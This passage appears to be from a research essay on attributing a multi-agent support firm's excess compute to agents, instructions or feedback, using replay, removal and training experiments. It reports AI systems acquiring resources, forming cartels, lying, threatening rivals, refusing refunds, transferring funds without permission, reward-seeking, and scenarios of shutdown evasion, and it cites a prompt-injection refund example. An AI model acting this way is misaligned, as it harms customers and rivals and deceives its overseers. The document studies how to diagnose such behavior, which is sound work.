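If the excess disappears when the orchestrator is removed, the orchestrator may have planned it, or the assignments and approving messages it sent may have been enough to cause it. To distinguish these, the engineer could replace the orchestrator with a simple program that sends copies of its usual assignments and messages. If the excess returns, it did not depend on the orchestrator planning during the week, although earlier planning may have shaped the assignments.

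Removing the orchestrator may not remove central control, because one of the remaining peers can start coordinating the others. This happened in a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Before treating a run as free of central control, the engineer should check the trace for an agent that has started assigning work.

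## Removing components and re-running recorded runs

When a group of agents fails at a task, developers often read the trace, or have a language model read it, to name the agent and the step at fault. Checking a trace for an agent that has taken charge is one example. This doesn't require running anything again, but the trace alone is often not enough to identify a cause. Engineers can also restart a recorded run with one thing changed, or run the whole system without one of its parts.

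Researchers developed most of these methods to explain failed tasks. The methods need some adapting before they can explain why the support firm ends a successful week with too much compute.

### Finding the fault by reading

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the usual benchmark for trace reading, which is built from the failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. In each of 184 cases, human experts labeled the agent responsible and the "decisive error", the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best methods in 2025 identified the right agent 53.5 percent of the time and the right step 14.2 percent of the time.

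The definition of a decisive error is counterfactual, but the experts applied it by reading logs, without correcting the step and running the system again. They spent 84 hours labeling and were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their labels. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the cases and considered 14 labels uncertain. In seven of the 14, they saw no clear error at the labeled step. GPT-5 agreed with the uncertain labels 7 percent of the time and with the other 15 labels 53 percent of the time, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be due to wrong labels.

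Newer models score much higher. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52 percent of short runs, which average nine steps. In long runs, which average 29 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 found the right step in 39 percent of runs, and Claude Opus 5 found the right agent in 82 percent. All the percentages for long runs are multiples of 1/28, so 39 percent probably means 11 runs out of 28.

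Zheng and colleagues also examined the internal activations of small open models. A simple classifier that read the activations of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters identified the faulty step in 48 percent of short runs, while the model's own answers were correct at most 14 percent of the time. They conclude that models encode more information about the fault than their answers contain. However, the classifier was trained on labeled examples, so part of its advantage may come from learning where labeled mistakes usually occur.

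A judge also needs to see what the agents saw. The Who&When logs contain what agents wrote but not everything they read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failed runs with complete inputs. The best method without re-runs named the right agent 65.9 percent of the time and the right step 30.3 percent of the time, compared with 54 and 17 percent with only the agents' outputs. Letting the judge restart the system at suspicious steps raised step accuracy to 33.3 percent. The judge knew the task's correct answer in all these tests. Without that answer, step accuracy with re-runs was 27.6 percent.

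Accuracy also depended on when the mistake happened. In Magentic-One, a system whose orchestrator directs a fixed set of specialists, judges found 8 percent of the decisive steps that fell in the first third of a run and 52 percent of those in the last third. Yet most of Magentic-One's failures began early, with planning and routing. A judge reading the support firm's trace might notice Wednesday's request for compute and overlook the Monday assignment that prompted it.

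The benchmarks even differ on which step to blame. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it. Under Who&When, the error would be the invention, since correcting it is the earliest change that saves the run. Chen and colleagues would instead blame the checker, because the run could still recover until then.

Experts who use the same instructions disagree too. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, In, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to flag every faulty step in 289 runs. All three agreed on only 16.2 percent of the flagged steps, and 56.1 percent were flagged by only one expert. For example, one expert might think that an agent should have searched the web first, while another finds it reasonable to start by writing code. The researchers conclude that a failure often has several plausible explanations, and that benchmarks with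 one correct answer underrate the models. Experts can also be wrong, and their votes alone don't show whether they disagree because of an error or because the failure has several causes. Re-runs can help here, and Ma and colleagues found that different changes could each repair the same failed run.

### Redrawing one decision

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a tool for counterfactual replay. In its example, a customer writes to a support agent and tells it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Issuing the refund does the damage, but that step follows mechanically from the decision before it.

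The tool works as follows:

1. It records exactly what the agent had in front of it at each step, including its instructions, the available tools and all earlier messages.
2. It restarts the run at one step, with everything before that step unchanged, and lets the same model decide again.
3. It lets the run continue to the end. Because a model's choices vary, it does this many times.
4. It compares how often the re-runs end badly with what happened in the recorded run.

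Suppose the recorded run ended in a refund, the bad outcome, but only 20 percent of the re-runs that start at the decision do. Redrawing the decision then lowers the chance of a refund by 80 percentage points.

But restarting earlier gives the same result. If the tool restarts at the order lookup, the agent still has to make the decision again afterward, and again only 20 percent of runs end in a refund. The lookup therefore appears to matter as much as the decision, even though it has no bearing on the refund. Shah addresses this with a point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. Here that step is the decision, because restarting after it no longer prevents the refund.

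A weakness of the rule is that more re-runs make smaller effects distinguishable from zero. With enough re-runs, the rule would pick a late step that rescues one run in a hundred. An engineer could avoid this by also requiring a minimum effect size.

Examining one step at a time also counts joint effects twice, as it did with the support firm's goal and division of work. Shah checked this on artificial models in which he had planted the causes. In one of them, the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong, and a third step has no effect. He gives the total effect of the recorded steps as 1 − q² = 0.91, so the probability q that a redrawn step goes wrong is 0.3. Restarting at the first step redraws both and has an effect of 0.91, while restarting at the second keeps the first error and has an effect of 0.70. The two effects sum to 1.61, which is more than the total. The exact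 Shapley values are 0.455 for each of the two steps and 0 for the third. The tool estimated them as 0.44, 0.45 and about 0.

The check shows that the arithmetic works, but it involved no language model. Replaying real agents is harder. Hosted models can give different answers to identical inputs, so the tracing tool reports how often a replay reproduces the recorded action. The agents' tools must also have no lasting effects, because repeated replays could otherwise issue real refunds each time. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools.

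### Correcting a step

A redraw tests what the same agent might have done instead. Other replay tools, such as *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) and DoVer, insert a better action.

| Tool | What it changes | What counts as finding the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Agent Replay | The same model makes one decision again | The latest step with a clear effect on the outcome |
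| AgenTracer | A model that knows the right answer corrects one action | The earliest correction that leads to success |
| CausalFlow | A model makes a small edit to one step, with three tries | Any edit that leads to success |
| DoVer | A model edits the orchestrator's plan or its instructions to subagents | Success in at least two of three re-runs |

AgenTracer also does the reverse, corrupting one step of a successful run so that if the run then fails, the cause is known. It uses more than 2,000 runs with corrected or planted faults to train a small model to read traces. On Who&When, that model outperformed much larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

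However, a correction can rescue a run at a step where nothing went wrong. If a model that knows the answer gives an agent a good hint early on, the agent may avoid a mistake it would otherwise have made much later. Bonagiri and colleagues provide some evidence that knowing the answer matters. CausalFlow, which they tested on single agents, repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7 percent. On one difficult web-search benchmark it repaired 21.9 percent, but removing the correct answer from the model's prompt lowered that rate by 21 percentage points. On web tasks, CausalFlow used a language model to predict whether an edited run would succeed instead of re-running the system. A manual audit confirmed 86 to 91 percent of the repairs the model had approved.

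DoVer comes closest to what the support firm needs, because it can both change the orchestrator's assignments and refute a suspicion. In one case, a model produced the suspicion that a run had failed because the browsing agent could not find a data file. DoVer told the agent to open the file, which the agent had already done. The agent did so again and the run still failed, which refuted the suspicion. On the harder tasks, from Who&When, DoVer confirmed about 15 percent of suspicions and refuted 14 to 21 percent. Around 60 percent stayed unresolved, often because the agents could not carry out the new instruction.

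The re-runs succeeded 17.6 percent of the time on those tasks and 49 percent of the time on a set of math problems. Some failed runs would succeed on a second try without any edit, so both these success rates and the firm's excess need to be compared with results from unedited re-runs.

### Removing, imagining, replacing and rewriting

Replay concerns one run at a time. To find out what an agent contributes in general, researchers often remove it and see how the group's results change. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared removal with three alternatives: asking a language model to imagine the group without the agent, running the agent on a different model, and having an automatic optimizer rewrite its prompt. They tested all four methods on groups of GPT-5.4 agents in the arrangements that Kim and colleagues had used. They calculated every agent's Shapley value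 for task success under each method, and the four methods ranked the agents differently.

Imagined removals took little compute but were unreliable. On PlanCraft, the Minecraft planning task that Kim and colleagues also used, they disagreed with real removals in 30 to 52 percent of cases. In most of these disagreements, the judge predicted that the group would succeed without the agent, but it failed. In groups with a central orchestrator, all four judges were less accurate than always guessing the average success rate. They still ranked the results roughly correctly there, but in hybrid groups their rankings had almost no relation to the real ones. Using a stronger judge didn't reliably help, and GPT-5.4 was less accurate than the smaller GPT-5-mini.

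The methods also differed in how widely they spread the credit. Lu and colleagues measured this by entropy, which here is 1 if all agents matter equally and 0 if only one matters. These are their PlanCraft results:

| Method | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real removal | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Imagined removal | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Different model | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
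| Rewritten prompt | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

In centralized and hybrid groups, removal concentrates credit on a few agents, especially the orchestrator, while changing the model spreads it almost evenly. This is partly because a group may be unable to run without its orchestrator, in which case its score falls to zero regardless of the quality of the orchestrator's decisions. In the support firm, removing the orchestrator would end the excess because no one would receive any tickets. This is another reason to replace it with the simple program that sends out its usual assignments.

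Removing agents one at a time usually gave a ranking similar to the Shapley values, with average correlations of 0.66 to 0.82, and used 2 to 12 times fewer tokens. Agreement was much lower on the office benchmark WorkBench, at 0.10 to 0.50, because two agents there had the same job and removing either one changed little. They backed each other up, as the orchestrator's plan and the subagents' margins did in the support firm.

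The best method depends on what the company intends to change. Lu and colleagues used different scores to choose one agent whose prompt they would rewrite. The group of agents succeeded on 44.2 percent of tasks when they chose by the effect of removing agents, and on 48.0 percent when they chose by the effect of rewriting each prompt.

Their audit of MDTeamGPT shows that the ranking of agents also depends on which outcome is measured. MDTeamGPT is a group of agents that consult on medical cases, all running on GPT-5-mini. The researchers switched one agent at a time to a Qwen model, then measured the group's diagnostic accuracy and its score on medical ethics questions. The agents' rankings on the two measures were nearly opposite. Switching the Specialist agent slightly lowered accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06, more than any other switch. The Safety Reviewer was an exception,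 since switching it lowered both scores.

Switching the three agents that seemed to hurt ethics most raised the ethics score by 4 percentage points and left accuracy about the same. Removing three agents lowered it by 4.6 points. These effects are small, and the two scores come from separate sets of exam questions. Still, the agent most useful for closing tickets may not be the one behind the excess, so the support firm has to calculate each agent's contribution to the excess directly.

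### Testing for coordination in a group

Removing agents can show which ones matter without showing whether they act together. Riedl (2025) proposes a statistical test for acting together in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. In his experiment, ten GPT-4.1 agents each name a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses or know how many others there are. After each round, they all learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If everyone reacts the same way, the total swings back and forth, so the agents do better if some adjust a lot and others hold steady.

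The test looks for synergy, which is information that several agents provide together but not separately. A simple case is two coin tosses, where the question is whether they match. Either coin alone tells you nothing about the answer, but both together settle it. One of Riedl's measures is

S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σ_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})

where V is the group's total error in a round, X_k is agent k's guess relative to an equal share of the target, and I is the same measure of information as in Tran and Kiela's inequality. If S is positive, the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate contributions do, even when added up. A negative value is harder to interpret, because information that several agents share is subtracted several times.

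Riedl then shuffles the data to find what the pattern depends on. Some shuffles mix up which agent made which guess, and others shift the agents' guesses in time so they no longer line up. Groups with plain instructions had strong patterns over time but little coordination between agents. Giving each agent a personality produced stable differences between them. When the instructions also told agents to think about what others might do, those differences began to complement one another in pursuit of the target. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), which reviews the experiment, performance improved only in groups that combined distinct roles with a common direction.

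Since Riedl assigned the instructions at random, he can attribute the change in coordination to them. The measure alone could not support that conclusion. In the support firm, it might show that the subagents' holdings fit together in a way that separate safety margins would not explain, but a busy season or approval messages they all receive could also link their requests. The experiment also shows that agents can coordinate through shared feedback without exchanging messages, so cutting the links between the firm's subagents would not rule out coordination.

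### From failed tasks to unneeded resources

Unlike a task, which usually succeeds or fails, an excess varies in size and can grow over days or weeks. The outcome of a replay should therefore be an amount, such as the number of unneeded units the firm holds on Friday evening, or the sum of the daily counts. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, suggest recording resource use, money and risk for every event in a trace. In their framework, a run is misaligned if some feasible alternative would have achieved at least as much at a lower cost. This identifies waste, but a clumsy agent can waste as much as one that acquires compute in case it is useful later.

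Replays also have to include successful runs. Trace-reading benchmarks contain only failures, and DoVer and CausalFlow also start from failures. But the support firm's excess can occur in weeks when every customer got an answer on time. A model that looks for a mistake in such a week may find nothing, since asking for 15 spare units is not obviously a mistake. The engineer also needs weeks without an excess. If the subagents received the same assignments in those weeks, the assignments cannot be the whole explanation.

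Finally, the cause may be a standing instruction present at every step, which tools that change one step at a time cannot identify. In *CausalLoss-Fin*, Sharma (2026) measured the effect of a similar limitation in simulated payment systems, where simple programs without language models lost money. In 365 of 545 cases, he had planted the cause in the messages between systems, for example by delaying or dropping one. A method that could change only the program's own actions wrongly attributed the losses in all 365 cases, a total of $114,383.40, to the program, and repairing what it had identified as the cause recovered none of the money.

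In 70 of the cases, two faulty messages were each enough to cause the loss. Repairing one message at a time never identified them, but searching for the smallest set of repairs that removed the loss always did. For the support firm, the search should cover instructions, communication links and the approval system as well as the agents' decisions. Causal Agent Replay can already change some of these, since it also lets the user edit an agent's history, replace a tool's result or switch the model from a chosen step onward.

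### One week of the support firm, run again

Suppose the firm answered every ticket on time last week and finished with 160 units of compute, 60 more than it needed. The company's standing instructions to the orchestrator include the sentence "No queue may ever stall", which the orchestrator copied into each assignment. The refund agent asked for 20 extra units on Monday, the technical agent for 15 on Tuesday and the complaints agent for 25 on Wednesday.

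The engineer restores the recorded state at several points and runs the rest of the week 100 times from each. The engineer simulates the approval system and the customers, because the customers' recorded messages no longer fit once the agents write something different. All the figures are invented.

| Restart just before | Average excess on Friday |
|---|---|
| The orchestrator's assignments on Monday | 45 units |
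| The refund agent's request on Monday | 45 |
| The technical agent's request on Tuesday | 50 |
| The complaints agent's request on Wednesday | 50 |
| Thursday morning | 60 |

The exact wording of the assignments that Monday made no difference. Redrawing them lowers the excess by 15 from the recorded 60 units, but so does keeping them and restarting right after them. The point-of-commitment rule picks the complaints agent's request, the last point at which a restart still lowers the excess. Subtracting each row from the next shows that the refund agent's request accounts for 5 of the 15 units and the complaints agent's for the other 10, because both agents asked for more than they usually do.

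Those 15 units are this week's bad luck. The other 45 are what the firm ends up with on average, and redrawing decisions will not remove them, because the agents decide again under the same instructions. To explain them, the engineer has to change the conditions that last all week, each time restarting on Monday morning:

| Change | Average excess on Friday |
|---|---|
| None | 45 units |
| Hide the overall goal from the orchestrator | 44 |
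| Delete "No queue may ever stall" from its instructions | 15 |
| Keep the sentence there, but remove it from the assignments | 16 |
| Delete the sentence and hide the goal | 14 |

If the excess typically varies by 10 units from one re-run to the next, the difference between two averages of 100 re-runs has a margin of error of about 3 units. Hiding the goal therefore has no detectable effect, even when the sentence is also deleted, so the goal does not seem to be a backup cause. Deleting the sentence lowers the excess by about 30 units. Deleting it only from the assignments lowers it by the same amount, so the sentence acts through what the subagents read, which fits the decomposition explanation.

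The engineer can also add the sentence to runs that lacked it, much as AgenTracer plants faults in successful runs. Suppose a version of the firm without the sentence had a week with no excess. Re-running that week unchanged gives an average excess of 14 units, and adding the sentence to the assignments raises the average to 43. The engineer should compare 43 with 14 rather than with the recorded zero, because the recorded week was a lucky one. For the same reason, the engineer should choose the weeks to replay at random, which also avoids the circular analysis that Järviniemi and colleagues warn about.

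About 14 units remain after both the sentence and the goal are removed. They could come from the shared model or from feedback, and replaying a week cannot undo the effects of feedback from past training.

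## Tests for feedback during training and during a run

Feedback during training changes the model itself, so every re-run of the support firm's week includes its effects. Feedback during a run, such as scores, budgets, retries and replies from other agents, leaves the model alone and changes only what the agents read or what they may use. An engineer has to remove each in a different way, and each predicts a different trend:

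| Feedback | How to remove it | Trend it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Training on scores | Train a second copy from the same starting point, without those scores | Requests change with the amount of training, but are about as common on Monday as on Friday |
| Scores and messages during the week | Withhold or alter them, and keep the same model | Requests grow during the week, and clearing the agents' memory resets them |
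| Budgets based on past use | Fix the budget in advance | The excess grows from week to week, even after the software clears every agent's memory |

Some feedback occurs between training and a run. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes selection in deployment, where a customer gives the next job to the instance that completed the last one. The support firm's owner might try several versions of the orchestrator's instructions and keep whichever scores best. A version that encourages spare compute could be kept without any training or any agent seeing a score. The owner could remove this feedback by choosing the version at random.

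### How training spreads a behavior

Reinforcement learning often uses a method called GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. An attempt's advantage is its score minus that average, divided by the spread of the group's scores.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics, the replicator equation, to predict how this changes a model's behavior. If p is the share of attempts that contain some behavior, the equation implies

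ln[p_t / (1 − p_t)] = ln[p_0 / (1 − p_0)] + k d t

where t counts batches of training, k measures how fast the model learns, and d is the average advantage of attempts with the behavior minus that of attempts without it. This form assumes that d stays constant.

Suppose the firm's model requests extra compute in 10 percent of practice weeks, and those weeks score slightly better, so that kd is 0.05. After 60 batches, the odds of a request have grown by a factor of e³, about 20, and the model requests extra compute in 69 percent of weeks. If the company charges for compute and kd becomes −0.05, the share falls to about 0.6 percent after the same number of batches.

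Training can make requests for compute more common even if the extra compute doesn't improve the score. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a small simulation in which the reward depended only on an action's hidden quality. A separate trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative. In the support firm, a model that plans carefully might close tickets faster and also ask for more compute. Training would then make the requests more common along with the careful planning. The engineer could test for this by training another copy with an approval system that grants requests at random. If requests spread just as fast when the grants make no difference to the score, they are probably spreading because they are correlated with something else that improves it.

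A behavior that never appears in practice cannot spread this way, because training has no example of it to reinforce. It is therefore worth measuring, before training begins, how common the behavior is and how well it scores. The Beam researchers did this for behaviors relevant to alignment, fitted the learning constant to a single run, and compared their predictions with 318 post-training runs. Prevalence and advantage together predicted the results better than prevalence alone, including that certain changes to the reward would suppress misbehavior. An engineer who makes such a prediction before training has much better evidence for the feedback explanation than one who finds a rising trend and then looks for a reward that fits it.

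*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) generalizes this approach. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, breaks the change in how common a trait is into separate training pressures and measures each one. The support firm would then ask which pressures raised the compute requests, and by how much, instead of whether training rewarded excess compute.

### A rise and fall in OLMo-3

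Under the simplest feedback hypothesis, instrumental behavior should increase steadily during reinforcement learning, because training rewards success and the behavior helps an agent succeed. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* tested 16 checkpoints, or saved versions, of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think on the same 76 written scenarios. The scenarios covered behaviors such as evading shutdown, hacking computers, self-copying and deceiving people. A judge model flagged responses that showed instrumental behavior.

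| Checkpoint | Responses flagged, of 76 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 19 | 25.0% |
| After preference training | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 175 | 26 | 34.2% |
| Step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Step 275 | 29 | 38.2% |
| Step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 9 | 11.8% |

Much of the early rise happened before reinforcement learning began. The developers first trained the model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then trained it on pairs of better and worse responses. That second stage accounts for 10 of the 16 additional flagged responses at the peak. Training on these pairs is also feedback, but its source and target differ from those of the later reward for correct answers.

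The peak at step 200 is uncertain, since the counts on either side of it were 26 and 29. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55 percent of the responses at that step, compared with 88 percent for the final model. The later decline is much clearer. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final model, 13 scenarios went from flagged to unflagged and only 3 went from unflagged to flagged. The rate for a larger model in the same family also fell, from 35.5 to 22.4 percent, although the study tested only its first and last stages.

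If the rise and fall are real, a constant advantage can't explain them, because with a fixed d the replicator equation moves the rate in only one direction. The advantage may have changed sign as the model learned other ways to succeed, or the behavior may have been correlated with different rewarded habits at different times. The rate could also fall, according to the study, because training that checks answers to math or coding problems gives little direct incentive to acquire resources or deceive anyone, though training on a long job with a budget might be different.

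The researchers cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, which may also have skewed the measurement. If later checkpoints reasoned for longer before proposing an action, the judge would have seen less of the planned action. The study tested one model's written answers, without tools or other agents, so it cannot show whether the final model would hold less compute in the support firm.

Engineers can avoid misjudging the effect of later training by testing several checkpoints. The rate was 21 percentage points higher at step 200 than after supervised fine-tuning, but 13 points lower in the final model.

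### Does the model act on its beliefs about the score?

Training can reinforce a behavior in a model that knows nothing about rewards. It can also produce a model that works out what its grader will reward and does that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader will reward. The paper tests this by checking whether changing the model's beliefs about the grader changes its behavior.

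To change the belief, they trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. Both copies were then given a coding task in which they had promised to be honest and could finish only by breaking that promise.

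The researchers applied this test to checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. An early checkpoint broke its promise 40 percent of the time when it believed the grader wanted completion, and 24 percent when it believed the grader wanted honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

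The documents must give the two authorities opposite preferences because models transfer beliefs between them. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law preferred a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must want it too, and adopted it. Later checkpoints might also have learned the documents more thoroughly, which would make any belief look more influential. Højmark and colleagues tested this with harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly followed the grader over other authorities, while conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little. Better learning of the documents therefore does not seem to fully explain the trend.

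The effect may not occur in every model, however. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same approach on OLMo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and did not find it. One possible reason is how varied the training was. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even when reasoning about reward is very rare at first. Guessing what a grader will reward can help in every environment, unlike a trick that works on only one kind of task. Nobody has shown that this explains the difference between o3 and OLMo 3, which also differ in many other ways.

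An engineer could adapt the test to the support firm by teaching two copies of the shared model opposite beliefs. One would learn that the company's scoring system rewards spare compute while the managers prefer thrift, and the other would learn the reverse. If the first copy requested more excess compute than the second, the model would be planning for its score. If both requested the same excess, training might have left a simpler habit, or the work itself might be causing the requests.

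Even a model that plans for approval could have any of several goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes between models that want reward in the current episode, models that want training to reinforce each of their actions, and models that want companies to keep deploying them. Turning off the firm's weekly score might stop the first kind from acquiring compute, but the last kind could still acquire it to look indispensable.

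### Removing part of the training: Vending-Bench Arena

Anthropic's work on Claude comes close to a multi-agent test that removes training feedback and tracks outcomes including influence over others. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, AI agents run competing vending machines at the same location. Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed this to business-specific training and to training to resist adversarial agents. Anthropic left both out of Claude Opus 4.8, and Anderson writes that the behaviors disappeared.

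In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs reports that the model still formed price cartels, but less often than earlier versions. This reduction supports the feedback explanation, because Anthropic changed the training and the behavior became less common, as the explanation predicts.

But Opus 4.8 was also worse at running its business than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. It accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and it often left its machine mostly empty. Some of the improvement in conduct may come from lost business skill, much as hiding a goal can make an agent too confused to request resources. When Andon Labs lowered Opus 4.8's reasoning effort from "Max" to "High", the model traded much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. If its conduct remained good at that level, lost skill would be a less likely explanation.

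Removing both kinds of training together also doesn't show which one mattered. Either kind alone could have been enough to cause the misconduct, or it might have needed both. A factorial design would distinguish these cases by comparing four versions of the model, trained with both kinds, only the first, only the second, or neither. The rest of their training would have to be the same, which is rarely true of successive commercial releases.

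The behavior later returned in Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model used power-seeking and deceptive negotiating tactics that had largely disappeared in Opus 4.8. One instance planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate his prices. Fable 5 was also the only model to initiate price collusion against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. Anthropic may have reintroduced some similar training, or other training may produce the same behavior. The Opus 4.8 result is evidence about what contributed to misconduct in one line of models, and misconduct in the next may have a different source.

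### Feedback during a run

A fixed model can also change its behavior in response to what happens during a run. In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues described one form of this, which they called in-context reward hacking. A language model acts, sees the result in its input, and increasingly pursues the measured objective, causing harmful side effects. In one of their examples, an agent tries to make posts on Twitter more engaging and ends up making them more toxic. In another, an agent gets an error message because an account has too little money to pay a bill, so it transfers funds from elsewhere without permission. The error leads directly to the agent acquiring a resource, with no training in between.

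Later work has put more agents into such loops but has rarely varied the feedback. In *Workerville*, described earlier, other agents' encouragement to take shortcuts was one of three influences, and the outcome was unauthorized disclosure. In Vending-Bench Arena, rivals' prices affect each agent's sales. *Andon Labs*, a summary page about the company's tests, quotes Arena instructions for Claude Mythos Preview that also threatened underperforming agents with shutdown. Running the same market without the threat would show how much it contributes to the agents' behavior.

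Missing feedback can also affect an agent's behavior. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes an Arena run in which Claude Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty. Over six runs, it paid customers $8.54, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, so refusing refunds was not necessary for success. To test whether the missing penalty caused the refusals, experimenters could add a penalty halfway through the run and see whether the agent started paying.

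Suppose the support firm's agents receive a score each evening for tickets closed per hour. The engineer can alter that feedback in four ways:

- Withhold the score. If requests for compute fall, the score mattered, though possibly because it told the agents how busy they were.
- Scramble it, so that each agent receives the score from a randomly chosen day of another week. The agents get as much praise as before, but it no longer depends on what they did.
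- Delay it by two days. If the agents are responding to their scores, growth in their requests should also start about two days later. If the growth stays where it was, something else is probably driving it, such as a queue that gets longer toward Friday.
- Reward restraint by raising the score when an agent returns unused compute. If the excess falls, feedback can control it, but the original score may still have had nothing to do with it.

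The same designs work during training. Scrambling is particularly useful there because a copy trained on shuffled scores gets as many updates and as much practice as the ordinary copy. Comparing the two separates the effect of what the scores rewarded from the effect of more training. Delaying scores is less useful because training can still assign a late score to the action that earned it.

### A budget that ratchets upward

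Feedback can also act through the approval system, even if no agent responds to praise. For example, a run of the support firm might last ten weeks, with 100 units of compute being enough for an ordinary week. The approval system sets next week's budget at 20 percent above this week's use. Agents spend half of any spare units double-checking answers that are already correct.

If the need is N, the budget is B, the agents use a share s of the spare units, and the system multiplies use by m, then next week's budget is

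B′ = m [N + s(B − N)]

With N = 100, s = 0.5 and m = 1.2, a firm that starts with 100 units gets 120 in the second week, 132 in the third and 139 in the fourth. By the tenth week it gets almost 150, where the budget settles. The firm then holds 50 units more than it needs, although nobody planned for them. If the agents used 90 percent of their spare units instead of half, m × s would exceed 1 and the budget would grow without limit.

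A rule against cutting budgets makes this kind of increase permanent. Suppose the firm's budget has reached 150 units when a sale raises the need to 130 for one week. The agents use 140 units, so the next budget is 168. The following week is ordinary, and the agents use 134. The formula would now lower the budget to about 161 and eventually return it to 150, but the rule keeps it at 168, 18 units higher than before the sale.

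Clearing the agents' memory every Monday would not stop this, because the history is in the approval system's records. Changing the model might slow it slightly if the new model double-checks less. The most direct test is to fix the weekly budget in advance, which breaks the loop without changing the agents, their goal or their assignments.

Planning could produce the same trend. An agent that knows the rule might waste compute on Friday afternoon to protect next week's budget. The engineer can distinguish this from the unplanned ratchet by separately varying the rule and what the agents believe about it. If the rule is active but the agents don't know about it, any growth comes from the loop alone. If the budget is fixed but the agents believe it depends on use, extra spending suggests they are planning to keep their budget.

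### When training creates a planner

The feedback and planning explanations may both be true, because training may reward agents for planning ahead until the model plans in new situations too. Feedback would then be the historical cause of the model's disposition to plan, and planning would be a present cause of this week's excess. Fable 5's reasoning about its competitor is a possible example. It included "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain", which is a plan for gaining influence regardless of what training made such plans likely.

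*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) uses an earlier essay's definition of a cognitive pattern as a computation inside an AI that influences its actions. Patterns gain or lose influence through selection, and a pattern's influence is the degree to which the actions would have been different without it. The definition therefore distinguishes a pattern's past selection from its present effect on actions. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) adds that rewarding a behavior can strengthen the motivation behind it as well as the skill. That motivation may then produce other behavior that the training never rewarded.

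To study both causes in the support firm, the engineer needs two copies of the model, one trained on the company's scores and one not. Each runs the firm with the orchestrator knowing the overall goal and with the goal hidden, and all four versions use the same assignments. Here are two invented sets of results:

| Weeks with an excess | Training created a planner | Training created a habit |
|---|---|---|
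| Trained on scores, goal known | 40% | 40% |
| Trained on scores, goal hidden | 12% | 38% |
| Not trained on scores, goal known | 11% | 11% |
| Not trained on scores, goal hidden | 10% | 10% |

In both sets, removing the training lowers the rate from 40 to 11 percent. Hiding the goal barely changes the habit's rate but lowers the planner's to 12 percent. For the planner, training raised the excess by 29 percentage points, and almost all of this increase depends on the orchestrator knowing the goal during the week.

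These claims are compatible because they concern changes made at different times. The effects of the two changes, 29 and 28 points, should not be added because both changes interrupt mostly the same chain of events. Shapley values would give 15.5 points to training and 14.5 to knowledge of the goal. The training affected the excess largely by creating an agent that uses the goal, so these shares, although they add up correctly, could wrongly suggest two separate contributions.

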